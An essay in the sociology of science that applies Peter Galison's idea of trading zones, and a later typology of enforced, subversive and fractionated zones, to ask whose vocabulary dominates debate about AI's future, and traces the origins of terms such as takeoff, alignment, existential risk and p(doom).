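# Power and vocabulary in debate about the future of AI: is it an enforced trading zone?

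## What is a trading zone, and who trades in the one about AI's future?

In the history and sociology of science, a trading zone is a setting where groups with different practices coordinate locally without agreeing on the meaning of what they exchange. The historian of physics Peter Galison took the idea from anthropologists' studies of peoples who barter despite very different beliefs. He had developed the framework by autumn 1989 and set it out at length in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of the instruments of particle physics. Other scholars have since applied it outside physics, for instance to water disputes in Florida and California.

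The debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is a plausible case of a trading zone. Computer scientists, online communities, economists, historians and scholars of war all take part, and many of them share a small vocabulary: *timelines* (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability), *takeoff* (how fast its abilities would grow from there), *alignment* (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), *compute* (the processing power needed to train and run it) and *p(doom)* (a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe). Most of these words come from machine learning or from the rationalists, a community that grew around the online forum LessWrong. Galison originally asked how disciplines manage to talk to one another at all, and answering that helps in judging whether sharing words this way is healthy.

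### Three professions and no common language

In twentieth-century physics, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each had their own journals, conferences and preprints. Galison points out in *Trading Zone*, a 1999 excerpt from his book, that experimenters and theorists also often disagreed about which entities exist and what would demonstrate their existence.

Under the leading account of science at the time, it was hard to see how experimenters and theorists could work together. Thomas Kuhn had argued in the 1960s that a scientific community shares a paradigm, meaning a picture of what the world contains, how to study it and which laws hold, and that communities with different paradigms cannot fully translate each other's claims. Kuhn was thinking of communities separated by a scientific revolution, such as the followers of Newton and of Einstein. In his 2010 essay *Trading with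 the Enemy*, Galison recalled that he had hoped to soften this account. If experiment could continue undisturbed while theory changed abruptly, physics as a whole would hold together, like a stone wall with overlapping courses. But his experimenters and theorists met Kuhn's criteria for separate communities. That left him with gaps between colleagues in the same building as well as between generations, and no explanation of how any of them cooperated.

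The physicists did cooperate, agreeing on what to measure while disagreeing about what mass was. In the first years of the twentieth century, Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham held that the electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Einstein started from clocks and rulers and made no such claim. Walter Kaufmann was measuring how electric and magnetic fields bend the paths of fast electrons, and all three theorists accepted that his measurements bore on their theories. Lorentz conceded that he would have to give up his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly, but he produced predictions for the same quantity.

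Galison came to think that the problem was how historians pictured language. They had learned to describe scientific practice as local, tied to particular laboratories and techniques, but they still treated each theory as a complete language, like French or German, which a person either translates or fails to translate. So he turned to linguists who study border regions, where people communicate with much less than a full language.

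### Trading with less than full agreement

The core of Galison's answer is incomplete coordination. If one person trades a salt shaker for a statuette, the statuette may have been a religious object to its old owner and be an ornament to its new one. They can still trade because they need to agree only that one item may be exchanged for the other. Galison calls such an agreement thin because it leaves out most of what each side believes about the object. In the same way, an experimenter can use a theorist's prediction without following the mathematics behind it, and the theorist can use the experimenter's data without knowing why anyone trusts the liquid hydrogen in the detector.

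A group thins its own language when it speaks to outsiders, and Galison calls the simplified result out-talk. His best example is a textbook. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write one book on quantum field theory and ended up with two. The first volume, written with experimenters in mind, consists largely of procedures for calculating how likely a collision is by drawing diagrams and turning them into expressions according to set rules. The second, for theorists, has the proofs. Even the central symbol stands for different things, the wave function of a single particle in the first volume and an operator that creates and destroys particles at every point of space and time in the second. Readers of either volume can still agree about how a photon recoils from an electron.

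On this account, out-talk is not merely simplified language. Some calculations in the volume for experimenters are more elaborate than the proofs in the other volume, and Bjorken and Drell suspected that the rules might outlast the theory that produced them.

Repeated trade can build a language. Galison (2005), in *Material Culture, Theoretical Culture, and Delocalization*, distinguishes three degrees of development. A jargon is a few isolated terms that let people deal with each other. A pidgin has enough structure for more complicated exchanges, though nobody speaks it as a first language. A creole is rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Police Motu, from what is now Papua New Guinea, was one of the languages that gave him the idea. The Motu used a simplified version of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. Colonial police, many of whom did not speak Motu natively,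 adopted this version and expanded it for their work, and it was eventually used in radio programmes and everyday life.

Trading zones have also formed within science, as at the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists and electrical engineers could at first barely communicate. According to Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, the mixture they worked out was recognisable by the end of the war as a new field, microwave physics, and students could later train in it directly. Biochemistry also became a field in this way.

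Pidgins don't always grow this way. Some that American soldiers and Koreans used during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. The eighteenth-century attempt to join Newton's mechanics to physiology died out, and "neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists had hoped to make into a field after 1945, mostly did too. Other pidgins merge back into one of their parent languages. A shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that a lasting common field will develop.

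### The clash over 317,206,375

The smallest trading zone Galison describes consisted of a single number. Since the nineteenth century, geometers had tried to count the curves of a given degree that lie on a given shape. In this case the shape was the quintic threefold, the set of solutions to one equation of degree five. It contains 2,875 lines (curves of degree one) and 609,250 conics (curves of degree two). Galison credits the count of conics to Joe Harris, but Philip Candelas and David Morrison, who were closer to the events, credit Sheldon Katz and are probably right. Curves of degree three were much harder, and two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, tried to count them by computer.

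Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa and two colleagues reached the same problem from string theory, which needs ten dimensions. Four are the familiar ones, and the other six curl up into a shape called a Calabi–Yau manifold. The quintic threefold is one of these. Physicists had begun to suspect that such shapes come in pairs, called mirrors, and that both members of a pair give the same physics. One quantity, which measures how strongly particles interact, is very hard to calculate on the quintic because the curves on it contribute quantum corrections. The mirror has no such corrections, so the physicists calculated the quantity there, translated the result back to the quintic, and used it to work out the numbers of curves.

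Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide for his fellow mathematicians, lays out the result as a series:

5 + 2,875*q* + 4,876,875*q*² + …

*n*₁ is the number of lines and *n*₂ is the number of conics. The coefficient of *q* is *n*₁, and the coefficient of *q*² is 8*n*₂ + *n*₁. So *n*₂ is (4,876,875 − 2,875) / 8 = 609,250, which matches the known figure. The later coefficients give *n*₃, *n*₄ and so on by similar arithmetic. The physicists offered to go as far as *n*₁₀ within hours.

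For degree three they had 317,206,375. Ellingsrud and Strømme had 2,682,549,425, more than eight times as many.

In the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's 2024 interview *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation*, Candelas recalled that people took sides by profession. Geometers backed the Norwegians' method, which they understood in principle, and physicists backed the string calculation. The dispute lasted about a year, until an elementary mistake turned up in one of the Norwegians' computer programs. After correcting it, they too got 317,206,375. The geometer Herb Clemens sent the physicists an email that read "Physics wins". In Morrison's guide, the words "Not any more!!" follow a sentence about apparent difficulties with *n*₃.

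The mathematicians and physicists had not accepted each other's idea of a good argument. According to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024), there was no rigorous proof of the physicists' general statement about curves until Alexander Givental's in 1996. But each side now wanted something from the other. The mathematicians had seen an easy way to get results that had taken them decades, and the physicists wanted to understand the spaces used in string theory. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

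The exchange between mathematicians and physicists was slower and more awkward than that list suggests. Candelas remembered mathematicians who shut the office door before talking to him because they did not want colleagues to see them with a physicist. When the geometer Victor Batyrev lectured at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on objects that later changed the direction of the physicists' work for years, nobody in the audience followed him, and Katz had to explain it afterwards. Galison notes that physicists often took up algebraic geometry without the mathematicians' standards of rigour, which horrified many mathematicians.

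### Fluency without the skill

Katz and Morrison could do geometry and also follow the physicists. The sociologist Harry Collins called the second ability interactional expertise. During years of fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists, he could hold technical conversations with them although he could not do their work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes interactional expertise as an understanding of a practice gained through its spoken language alone, and contributory expertise as the ability to carry out the practice. A fluent outsider can make sound technical judgements and pass for an insider in conversation, but cannot build the detector. Collins and Evans conjecture that conversation alone could never distinguish the two kinds of expert, though they admit this may be wrong. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) adds that the line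 blurs when the practice itself consists of language. Training an AI model is clearly different from talking about it, but forecasting what AI will do to the world is mostly talk and estimation, so anyone who masters the vocabulary is already some way towards being a forecaster.

### The parties to the AI exchange

**Machine-learning researchers** design and train AI systems at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They have the contributory expertise on the technical side, but their training does not cover wages, wars or institutions, so they need people who can tell them how their systems will affect these. Many also want governments to hear their predictions, whether warnings or reassurances.

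**Rationalists and effective altruists** overlap heavily. Rationalists try to state their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many rank AI catastrophe among the most pressing problems. Both groups want specialists to supply evidence that sharpens their estimates and to take the danger seriously.

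**Economists** study growth, employment and prices. To say anything about AI, they need people who know the technology to tell them which tasks it can do, at what cost and how soon. In return, they can offer formal models of how a new technology changes an economy.

**Historians** know how earlier technologies spread and how accurate predictions about them were. People in the debate often compare AI with the steam engine, electricity and the atomic bomb, and historians want those comparisons to be accurate. They also stand to gain an audience while decisions are still being made, which they seldom have.

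**Security scholars** study war, deterrence and arms control. They want to know how AI would affect the balance of power between states, and whether one government could check that another was keeping an agreement about AI. Their field has long studied how rivals bargain over dangerous technology.

Galison warned that the idea of a trading zone is useful only where there are distinct groups, each with coherent practices. Economists, historians and security scholars easily meet this condition. The rationalists have no university department, but they meet it too, because they have a forum, a body of shared reading and a settled habit of putting numbers on beliefs. The groups do overlap, since some machine-learning researchers are rationalists and some economists are effective altruists.

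The AI case differs from the geometers' in two ways that make it harder to judge. String theorists and geometers had roughly equal standing, but the parties to the AI debate may not, and Galison thought that unequal trade produces different languages than equal trade does. The geometers and physicists could also both calculate the same number, so somebody could find the faulty program and end the argument. Two people who disagree about when AI will outdo humans at most work have nothing comparable to check in the meantime. If one side's words come to dominate, that may be because they fit the subject best, or because the people who used them first had the money, the technical knowledge or the attention of governments. The question about this trading zone is therefore whose language everyone is speaking and whether the others chose it.

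## What makes a trading zone enforced, subversive or fractionated?

A 2007 typology of trading zones separates the question of whose language people speak from the question of whether they chose it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, the sociologists who wrote about interactional expertise, developed it with Michael Gorman, a social psychologist who studies how scientists work together. They observed that scholars often called any partnership between disciplines a trading zone if it combined their perspectives and produced a new shared language, and argued that this was only one of four possible results. They distinguished the four by asking whether the parties cooperate or one coerces the other, and whether they end up as one culture or remain several.

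| | The parties stay distinct | The parties merge |
|---|---|---|
| Free exchange | Fractionated trading zone | Inter-language trading zone |
| Forced exchange | Enforced trading zone | Subversive trading zone |

In *Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone*, a study of biologists and programmers who worked together on infectious disease, Rosbach (2010) treats the four kinds of trading zone as ideal types. A real exchange can fall between them.

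### The four kinds of zone

Galison's creoles belong in the inter-language trading zone. Biochemistry is an example, since chemists and biologists traded by mutual agreement.

In a fractionated trading zone the parties also trade freely, but each keeps its own culture, so they need some way to deal with each other. Collins, Evans and Gorman described two ways to do this. One is a boundary object, which each party can use for its own purposes without agreeing with the others about what it is. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed the idea in 1989 to describe the plants and animals that amateurs collected in California and that professionals in different fields used differently. Kemman (2021), in *Trading Zones of Digital History*, a study of historians who work with computer specialists, gives the example of a letter. A historian may build a narrative on it, while a computational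 linguist treats it as one data point for training a language model.

The other way is for somebody to learn both languages. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three interpreters who had spent more than thirty years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one. According to the abstracts on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, the job required them to be interactional experts in steelmaking. Ribeiro also found that the language barrier could help, because the Japanese and the Brazilians could not confront each other directly and the interpreters could keep their clashing beliefs and customs apart. Kemman notes that Collins, Evans and Gorman thought fractionated zones were the most common kind, especially those that rely on people like these interpreters.

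The example of an enforced trading zone is a Roman galley. The slaves rowed in return for food, water and their lives. They learned enough of their masters' language to deal with simple tasks, and the masters had no wish to learn from them. In the 2007 definition, which Rosbach quotes, the expertise of the elite stays "black boxed", meaning that outsiders see what it produces and those in power control who may understand how it works. Kemman describes a milder modern version, in which computer scientists dictate what a tool will do without explaining how it works or asking how historians would want to use it. Historians can also be the stronger side, if they order features from programmers without explaining what they need them for.

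In a subversive trading zone, the stronger side's way of doing things "gradually supplants the alternatives until it becomes the socially appropriate response", without anyone having to give orders. Rosbach's examples are the Windows operating system and VHS videotape, which became so dominant that their users had few other options and so grew more alike. Kemman suggests the scholarly equivalent would be programming replacing reading in historical research.

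### Why a dominant vocabulary points to subversion

If machine-learning researchers and rationalists have imposed their words on everybody else, so that economists, historians and security scholars all talk about *timelines* and *takeoff* as the rationalists do, the typology makes the zone subversive rather than enforced. In an enforced zone, the stronger side keeps its expertise to itself, so the others would not be fluent in its terms.

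In the strict sense, a trading zone is enforced when the stronger side both guards its knowledge and adopts nothing from the weaker side. This is a narrower claim than saying that one side dominates. A group that explains its terms to anyone who asks does not meet the definition, even if its language has taken over completely.

Rosbach instead holds that one language becomes dominant in both enforced and subversive zones, and that only the means differ. Institutions impose the language in an enforced zone, while it spreads gradually in a subversive one. The galley example is evidence against this, since the rowers pick up only scraps of their masters' language and remain a separate culture.

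Enforced and subversive zones are easy to confuse in practice. In a 2016 conference paper, *Trading Zones of Digital History*, Kemman classified an article by Pierre Mounier as describing an enforced zone. Mounier saw a coercive political side to the digital humanities, the use of computing in fields such as history and literature. In the 2021 book of the same title, Kemman classified the article under subversive zones because it describes how short-term competitive projects were changing the way humanities scholars work. Kemman added that no author seemed to have described the digital humanities as enforced.

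One exchange can be open in some respects and closed in others, which is part of why trading zones are hard to classify. Historians who use a ready-made program take on its makers' methods, as in a subversive zone. But they usually cannot see how the program reaches its results and have to trust it, which is closer to an enforced zone. Similarly, an exchange about AI could be subversive in its language and enforced in its evidence if a company talked freely about timelines but kept the measurements behind its forecasts secret.

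### Zones inside zones, and zones that change

Collins, Evans and Gorman allowed that one trading zone can sit inside another, and that a single collaboration can move from one kind of trading zone to another over time.

Wartime radar is a good example of one trading zone nested in another. The war compelled physicists and engineers to work together, but inside the laboratory they needed each other and had to bargain. Peacetime projects can have a similar structure. Kemman points out that collaborators negotiate within limits that their institutions and funders have already set. Whether such an exchange counts as free may depend on whether one considers the collaborators or their funders.

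Lekelia Jenkins followed a trading zone from its beginning to its failure. Rosbach reports Jenkins's finding that the zone changed kind when its participants took on new goals, or when the existing trade no longer met their old goals. These changes were often abrupt, but they took longer when they depended on interactional expertise, because somebody first had to learn a new way of speaking and build closer relationships.

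Kemman expects most collaborations to begin with the parties far apart, and some to end with them much alike. Participants may fear that outcome. Some physicists in *Image and Logic* compared themselves to flies and the engineers to spiders, meaning that a physicist who followed the engineers for too long might be unable to get back.

"Trading Zones Revisited", a chapter by the same three authors in *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies* (edited by Caudill, Conley and colleagues, 2019), keeps the four original kinds of trading zone and adds further categories. Kemman draws on the chapter to discuss people from different disciplines who work on the same problem, in parallel or one after another, without sharing much expertise, and software engineers who build a tool for a humanities project but have no research interest in it. Kemman tentatively classes these cases with enforced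 zones, because the parties stay distinct and little passes between them. "Enforced" seems too harsh a name for many of them, since an expert community may say little to its neighbours out of secrecy or simply for lack of time or interest.

### From coercion to power asymmetry

Force is the harder of the typology's two axes to apply. Galley slaves had no choice about taking part, but historians who join digital projects and economists who write about takeoff do. The 2016 paper used coercion as the axis. In the later book, Kemman objects that the word suggests a party that cannot make its own choices, which does not describe scholars who join a project willingly. But Kemman also thinks it too simple to call an exchange fully collaborative just because nobody was forced into it.

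Kemman's replacement is power asymmetry, a concept based on the work of Michel Foucault and Clarissa Hayward. For Foucault, a French philosopher, power acts on what people do and only indirectly on the people themselves. To govern is "to structure the possible field of action of others", that is, to shape what they are in a position to do. People can still resist by opposing the arrangement or leaving it, and power is easiest to observe when they do. Hayward, a political scientist, added that people can also move the boundaries of their own field of action. On her account, both parties have some power and both face constraints. Power can be a by-product of decisions made for other reasons, and it makes some actions possible while ruling out others.

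Kemman therefore calls a relation asymmetric to the extent that one party is less able to shape its own field of action, and the other party shapes that field more than the reverse. Suppose a project commits a computer specialist to writing an algorithm for certain historical texts and a historian to using it. The specialist gives up the chance to work on other data, and the historian gives up reading the texts in the traditional way. Each limits the other, but each can also do something they couldn't do before. The relation is asymmetric if the specialist's design determines which questions the historian can ask and the historian has no comparable say over the design.

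Power in the AI debate is better described as influence over which choices are easy than as coercion. Suppose a funder invites proposals on takeoff speeds. An economist can apply, propose a different question or ignore the invitation. Nobody has forced the economist to do anything, but the funder has affected which choice is easiest.

Hayward's work points to a weakness in the concept, because she denies that anyone can separate a person's authentic actions from those that result from power. If she is right, we cannot tell whether an economist adopted the AI vocabulary freely from whether they call it useful or complain about it. Almost every exchange is also asymmetric to some degree, so a critic could apply the label to any successful vocabulary. To be useful here, the concept needs evidence that does not depend on reading motives, such as what happens to people who refuse the vocabulary.

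Kemman also adds a third axis, engagement, which runs from people who share an office to people at institutes in different countries. Interactional experts hold together fractionated zones with close contact, and boundary objects hold together those without it. Subversive zones can also be connected or disconnected. In a disconnected one, a group's practices replace another's although the two hardly meet, as might happen to a scholar who learned the AI vocabulary entirely from reading. Enforced zones are always disconnected in this model, because there is no true engagement without an exchange of culture. The example of the galley fits this poorly, since masters and rowers shared a ship.

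### Trade between unequals

Critics could object that Galison's word "trade" implies a voluntary deal between equals and so hides domination. He replied that unequal parties still change each other, as historians of empire had already learned. Until about the mid-1960s, those historians described London remaking Delhi and Paris remaking Dakar, with no effect in the other direction. Likewise, a good history of French impressionism now has to include Japanese prints.

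His scientific example is radar. Before the Second World War, American radio engineers had far less prestige than theoretical physicists. The war brought the two groups together in a programme that the physicists controlled, though neither could have built working radar alone. The engineers routinely replaced a complicated component on paper with an equivalent circuit, a much simpler one that gives the same output for the same input, and ignored what went on inside the real component. Julian Schwinger, a young American theorist, spent part of the war finding equivalent circuits for microwave devices.

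Afterwards he treated collisions between particles in the same way, leaving out whatever made no difference to the final state. He based his approach to renormalisation on this. Renormalisation is the method for getting finite, precise predictions from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan, also reformulated the theory, and both men later won a Nobel Prize in Physics. Both said their wartime work had been important to the reformulation. So the most prestigious branch of physics took a method from a group of much lower standing.

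The physicists brought the engineers' rules for handling problems into quantum electrodynamics, but not their antennas or resonators. Galison calls these rules the syntax of the engineers' practice, as distinct from its lexicon, or stock of words. Some linguists had suggested that when unequal groups create a contact language, the subordinate group often supplies the syntax and the dominant group the words. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, where the physicists supplied terms and the engineers supplied strategies for calculation.

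He calls the pattern suggestive and says it may not be universal. The caution is justified, because he argues mainly from one episode. Police Motu also seems to be an exception, since its words came from the Motu even though the colonial government had the power.

Even so, if the hypothesis holds for the AI debate, a lopsided vocabulary is to be expected from any unequal exchange and does not show that the weaker disciplines contributed nothing. Their contribution would be the syntax, meaning the rules for combining the words and drawing conclusions from them, and economists' growth models are an obvious candidate. But rationalists also have a syntax, which is to attach a probability to a claim and revise it as evidence comes in. If the other disciplines adopt this method along with the words, and rationalists adopt nothing from them, the exchange is one-sided in syntax as well as vocabulary,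 and the linguists' pattern does not apply.

Galison also considers a difference in power so great that essentially nothing comes from the weaker side. He imagines a laboratory run like a colonial outpost, with no local materials, machinery or staff. He doubts that so complete a gap could exist, since enslaved people greatly changed even the societies that enslaved them. A strictly enforced zone is close to this extreme, so pure cases should be rare, and the galley is probably a simplification.

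### Four tests

These arguments give four tests that anyone can apply to a particular exchange.

Instead of asking whether the exchange is forced, we can ask whether a party can decline its terms without losing too much. The evidence is what happens to scholars who make their argument in the words of their own discipline. A shared vocabulary becomes more useful as more people adopt it, much as Windows did, so refusing it will be a disadvantage even if nobody applies any pressure. The losses that matter are therefore those that convenience cannot explain, such as being denied a grant or a hearing for an argument that was just as good in other words.

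One test is whether the exchange is two-way, so that the stronger side changes what it does because of the weaker. BioBike, an online platform for computational genomics, is a clear example. According to the abstract on Cardiff University's page, biologists and programmers extended its programming language together, and used the new terms both as working code and as a pidgin for talking to each other. The same page summarises a study by Evans of economic forecasters, who give clients special access to their expertise and get access to the clients' knowledge in return.

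Counting publications can give a rough measure. Kemman cites a study in which the computer scientist Stefan Jänicke and his collaborators counted papers on visualisations for distant reading, the analysis of large bodies of text by computer. The number rose from two in 2005 to 23 in 2015 in the digital humanities, but stayed between two and four a year in computer science. Kemman infers that ideas moved mainly towards the humanities. The radar case is a reason to be cautious about such counts, because a search for borrowed words in Schwinger's papers would probably have missed most of what he owed to the engineers.

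The typology's other axis is whether the disciplines stay distinct in their training, standards of evidence and sense of what counts as a good question. A practical check would be whether readers could tell an economist's paper about AI from a rationalist's essay with the names removed. Merging is not a bad sign in itself, as the biochemists merged by choice.

**Who sets the questions and measures?** This question comes from the idea that power shapes a field of action. People may be free to give any answer they like and still have no influence over the questions. Kemman quotes the political scientists Gary King and Daniel Hopkins, who say that computer scientists may want to find the needle in a haystack, while social scientists more often want to describe the haystack. A joint project that measures success by how well it finds needles has adopted the computer scientists' goal.

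Each kind of zone should give a different set of results:

| Test | Inter-language | Fractionated | Subversive | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a party decline at tolerable cost? | Yes | Yes | Less and less, as alternatives disappear | No |
| Does anything travel back? | Yes, into a new common language | Yes, through shared objects or interpreters | Little or nothing | Nothing, and the stronger side also guards its own expertise |
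| Do the disciplines stay distinct? | No, they form a new field | Yes | No, the weaker comes to resemble the stronger | Yes |
| Who sets the questions and measures? | The new community | Each for itself, with joint ones by negotiation | The stronger side, until the weaker takes them for its own | The stronger side |

Inter-language and subversive trading zones both end in a common language, so having one doesn't show which kind a zone is. They differ in whether that language contains anything from the weaker side. Results can also be mixed. If scholars can decline freely and stay distinct but the stronger side adopts nothing from them, the stronger side is most likely not paying attention.

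If the AI vocabulary spread because it was useful, we would expect scholars to drop the words where they do not help, alter them to suit their own problems and suffer little for doing so. In a subversive zone, they would keep using the words even where their own discipline has better ones.

The tests also need to be applied to one exchange at a time. Galison meant a trading zone to be a place of local coordination, and Kemman complains that writers on the digital humanities treat a worldwide field as a single zone. Economists may be able to bargain over terms that historians have to accept.

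## Where did the words used about AI's future come from?

Most of these words are older than the community that made them popular. By the time LessWrong opened in 2009, a statistician had long ago written about an *intelligence explosion*, a philosopher had defined *existential risk*, and *takeoff* had been a term in economics for half a century. Machine-learning researchers also borrowed words from physics and the computer industry. These histories are relevant to whether influence in the AI debate flows only from the people who build and forecast AI to everyone else.

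### Explosions and takeoffs

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had built a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur, which he thought might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He gave the idea its lasting name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and argued that such a machine would design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage, along with Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Although he saw the danger, Good also claimed in the 1965 paper that human survival depends on building such a machine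 early.

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine already far more intelligent than people, but the term now covers more. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it as an AI's rapid improvement from a "relatively modest" level to a superhuman one, so it could begin with a system much like existing ones.

Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong, later restated Good's idea as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence an AI gains from the intelligence it uses to improve itself. Economists reason about returns on investment in the same way. Suppose each round of self-improvement yields *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains add up to twice the first one and progress stalls, but if *r* is above 1, they grow without limit.

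*Takeoff* also has a history in economics. In "The Take-Off into Self-Sustained Growth" (1956), the economist W. W. Rostow used it for the two or three decades in which a country's investment rises from about 5 per cent of national income or less to over 10 per cent, after which growth more or less sustains itself. An early use about machine intelligence is in a September 1998 mailing-list message by Yudkowsky, who wrote that technology for enhancing human intelligence had "a relatively long takeoff time". He expected AI to go faster, because an AI could improve itself directly. Yudkowsky may have taken the word from Rostow, or both may have borrowed it from aviation.

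The meanings have diverged. Rostow's takeoff happens to a country and ends in steady growth. In LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, it happens to an AI system, which goes from roughly human-level ability to being able to control the fate of civilisation. The AI debate has since drawn on economics again. The economist Robin Hanson debated "hard takeoff" with Yudkowsky in 2008, and they later published the exchange as a book. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a more recent argument over terminology, one participant discusses whether world output would grow by 25 per cent a year before AI became very superhuman.

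### Words from philosophy, history and psychology

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom, a philosopher, presented the term as his own, writing in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* of "what I call 'existential risks'". The term covered much more than AI. In his rough ranking of sudden ways for humanity to go extinct, a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he still wrote of risks to "the entire future of humanity". People who discuss AI often use the term more narrowly, for extinction caused by AI.

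The term *transformative AI* comes from effective altruism. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement, defined it as AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects, so it avoids the question of whether a machine thinks as people do. It also uses the two revolutions as the measure of those effects, so readers need some idea of how large and fast the revolutions were to know what is being forecast.

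The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent years scoring experts' political predictions before his team entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. The team called its best 2 per cent of forecasters *superforecasters*. Most of the questions were about events within about a year. In the AI debate, the same people also estimate what will happen in 2050 or 2100, although nobody has yet been able to check whether their skill extends that far.

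A *reference class* is the set of cases in which someone counts how often something happens in order to estimate its probability. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach used the term in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) and advised choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Psychologists later made choosing such a class the first step in correcting overconfident predictions. The choice is awkward for AI because comparing it with electricity leads people to expect decades of gradual adoption, while comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species leads them to expect something much worse.

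That leaves *timelines*, an ordinary word with no known coiner, and *p(doom)*, the closest thing to a pure rationalist coinage. *P(doom)* apparently appeared on LessWrong in about 2009, and it attaches the mathematical notation for a probability to a word with no agreed definition. Some people count only extinction as doom, and others include a permanent loss of human control, so two people who both answer 10 per cent may be estimating different events.

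### Words from machine learning

Engineers and cloud companies used *compute* as a noun before AI researchers made it a standard measure of how much calculation goes into training a model. The term *scaling laws* came from physics, where it refers to relationships in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and his colleagues brought the phrase into wide use in AI with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. This means that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent.

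That result is about prediction error. In wider debate, people also use "scaling laws" for the belief that more compute will keep producing more useful abilities. That belief has held up well, but it is not part of the equation.

The word *alignment* has a more complicated history. Rationalists first used "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky (2001) called for in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He meant systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. A year later, in *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) started from economists' principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone with different aims to act on your behalf. They asked what happens when the agent is a machine that can perceive and do only a few things. The paper got little attention, and had 18 citations when a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Who else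 prefers AI alignment to AI safety* looked it up.

The present use of "alignment" dates from the autumn of 2014. According to a participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still had "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The participant recalled that Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, had suggested the word, but Russell told another participant in person that he had not coined the name. He had used similar language, though. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes his warning that a machine's objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

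The meaning of "aligned" then changed quickly. In December 2014 MIRI called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, but by July 2016 it used the word to mean aligned with the operators' interests. Economists' ideas have also returned to the subject. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the principal-agent framework to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

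| Term | Origin | First meaning | Present meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, statistician, 1959 and 1965 | Runaway improvement once machines far surpass people | A rapid rise from modest to superhuman AI |
| Existential risk | Bostrom, philosopher, 2002 | A threat of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of potential | The same, or loosely, extinction caused by AI |
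| Takeoff | Rostow, economist, 1956; used about machine intelligence by 1998 | The decades in which a country's growth becomes self-sustaining | AI's passage from about human level to superintelligence |
| Alignment | Shapiro and Shachter, 2002; MIRI and Russell, 2014 | Getting a machine with different aims to serve its user | Getting AI to pursue intended aims, or training a model to follow instructions |
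| AI safety | An engineering word that researchers worried about extinction adopted around 2015 | Preventing accidents in badly designed AI systems | Preventing all harms from AI, or only catastrophic ones |
| Timelines | Ordinary English | Events in order of date | Forecasts of when AI will reach some level |
| p(doom) | Probability notation; LessWrong, about 2009 | The probability of an unspecified doom | A person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe |
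| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, effective altruist, 2016 | AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | The same, or loosely, any very powerful AI |
| Scaling laws | Physics; common in machine learning from 2020 | Power laws between physical quantities | Power laws for a model's error, or loosely, the belief that bigger models will be abler |
| Compute | Computer industry | Processing capacity | The calculation, or the chips, used to train and run AI |
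| Superforecaster | Tetlock, psychologist, from 2011 | The top 2 per cent of his team's forecasters | Anyone with an excellent forecasting record |
| Reference class | Reichenbach, philosopher, 1949 | The cases that supply a frequency | The past cases someone chooses as a guide to AI |

### Borrowing is not the same as trade

Of the twelve terms in the table, only *p(doom)* looks like a rationalist invention, and even that uses mathematical notation. An economist who talks about takeoff, or a psychologist who talks about superforecasters, is using a word from their own discipline. These origins undermine the simplest version of the complaint about one-way influence, which is that rationalists and programmers invented a language and everybody else had to learn it.

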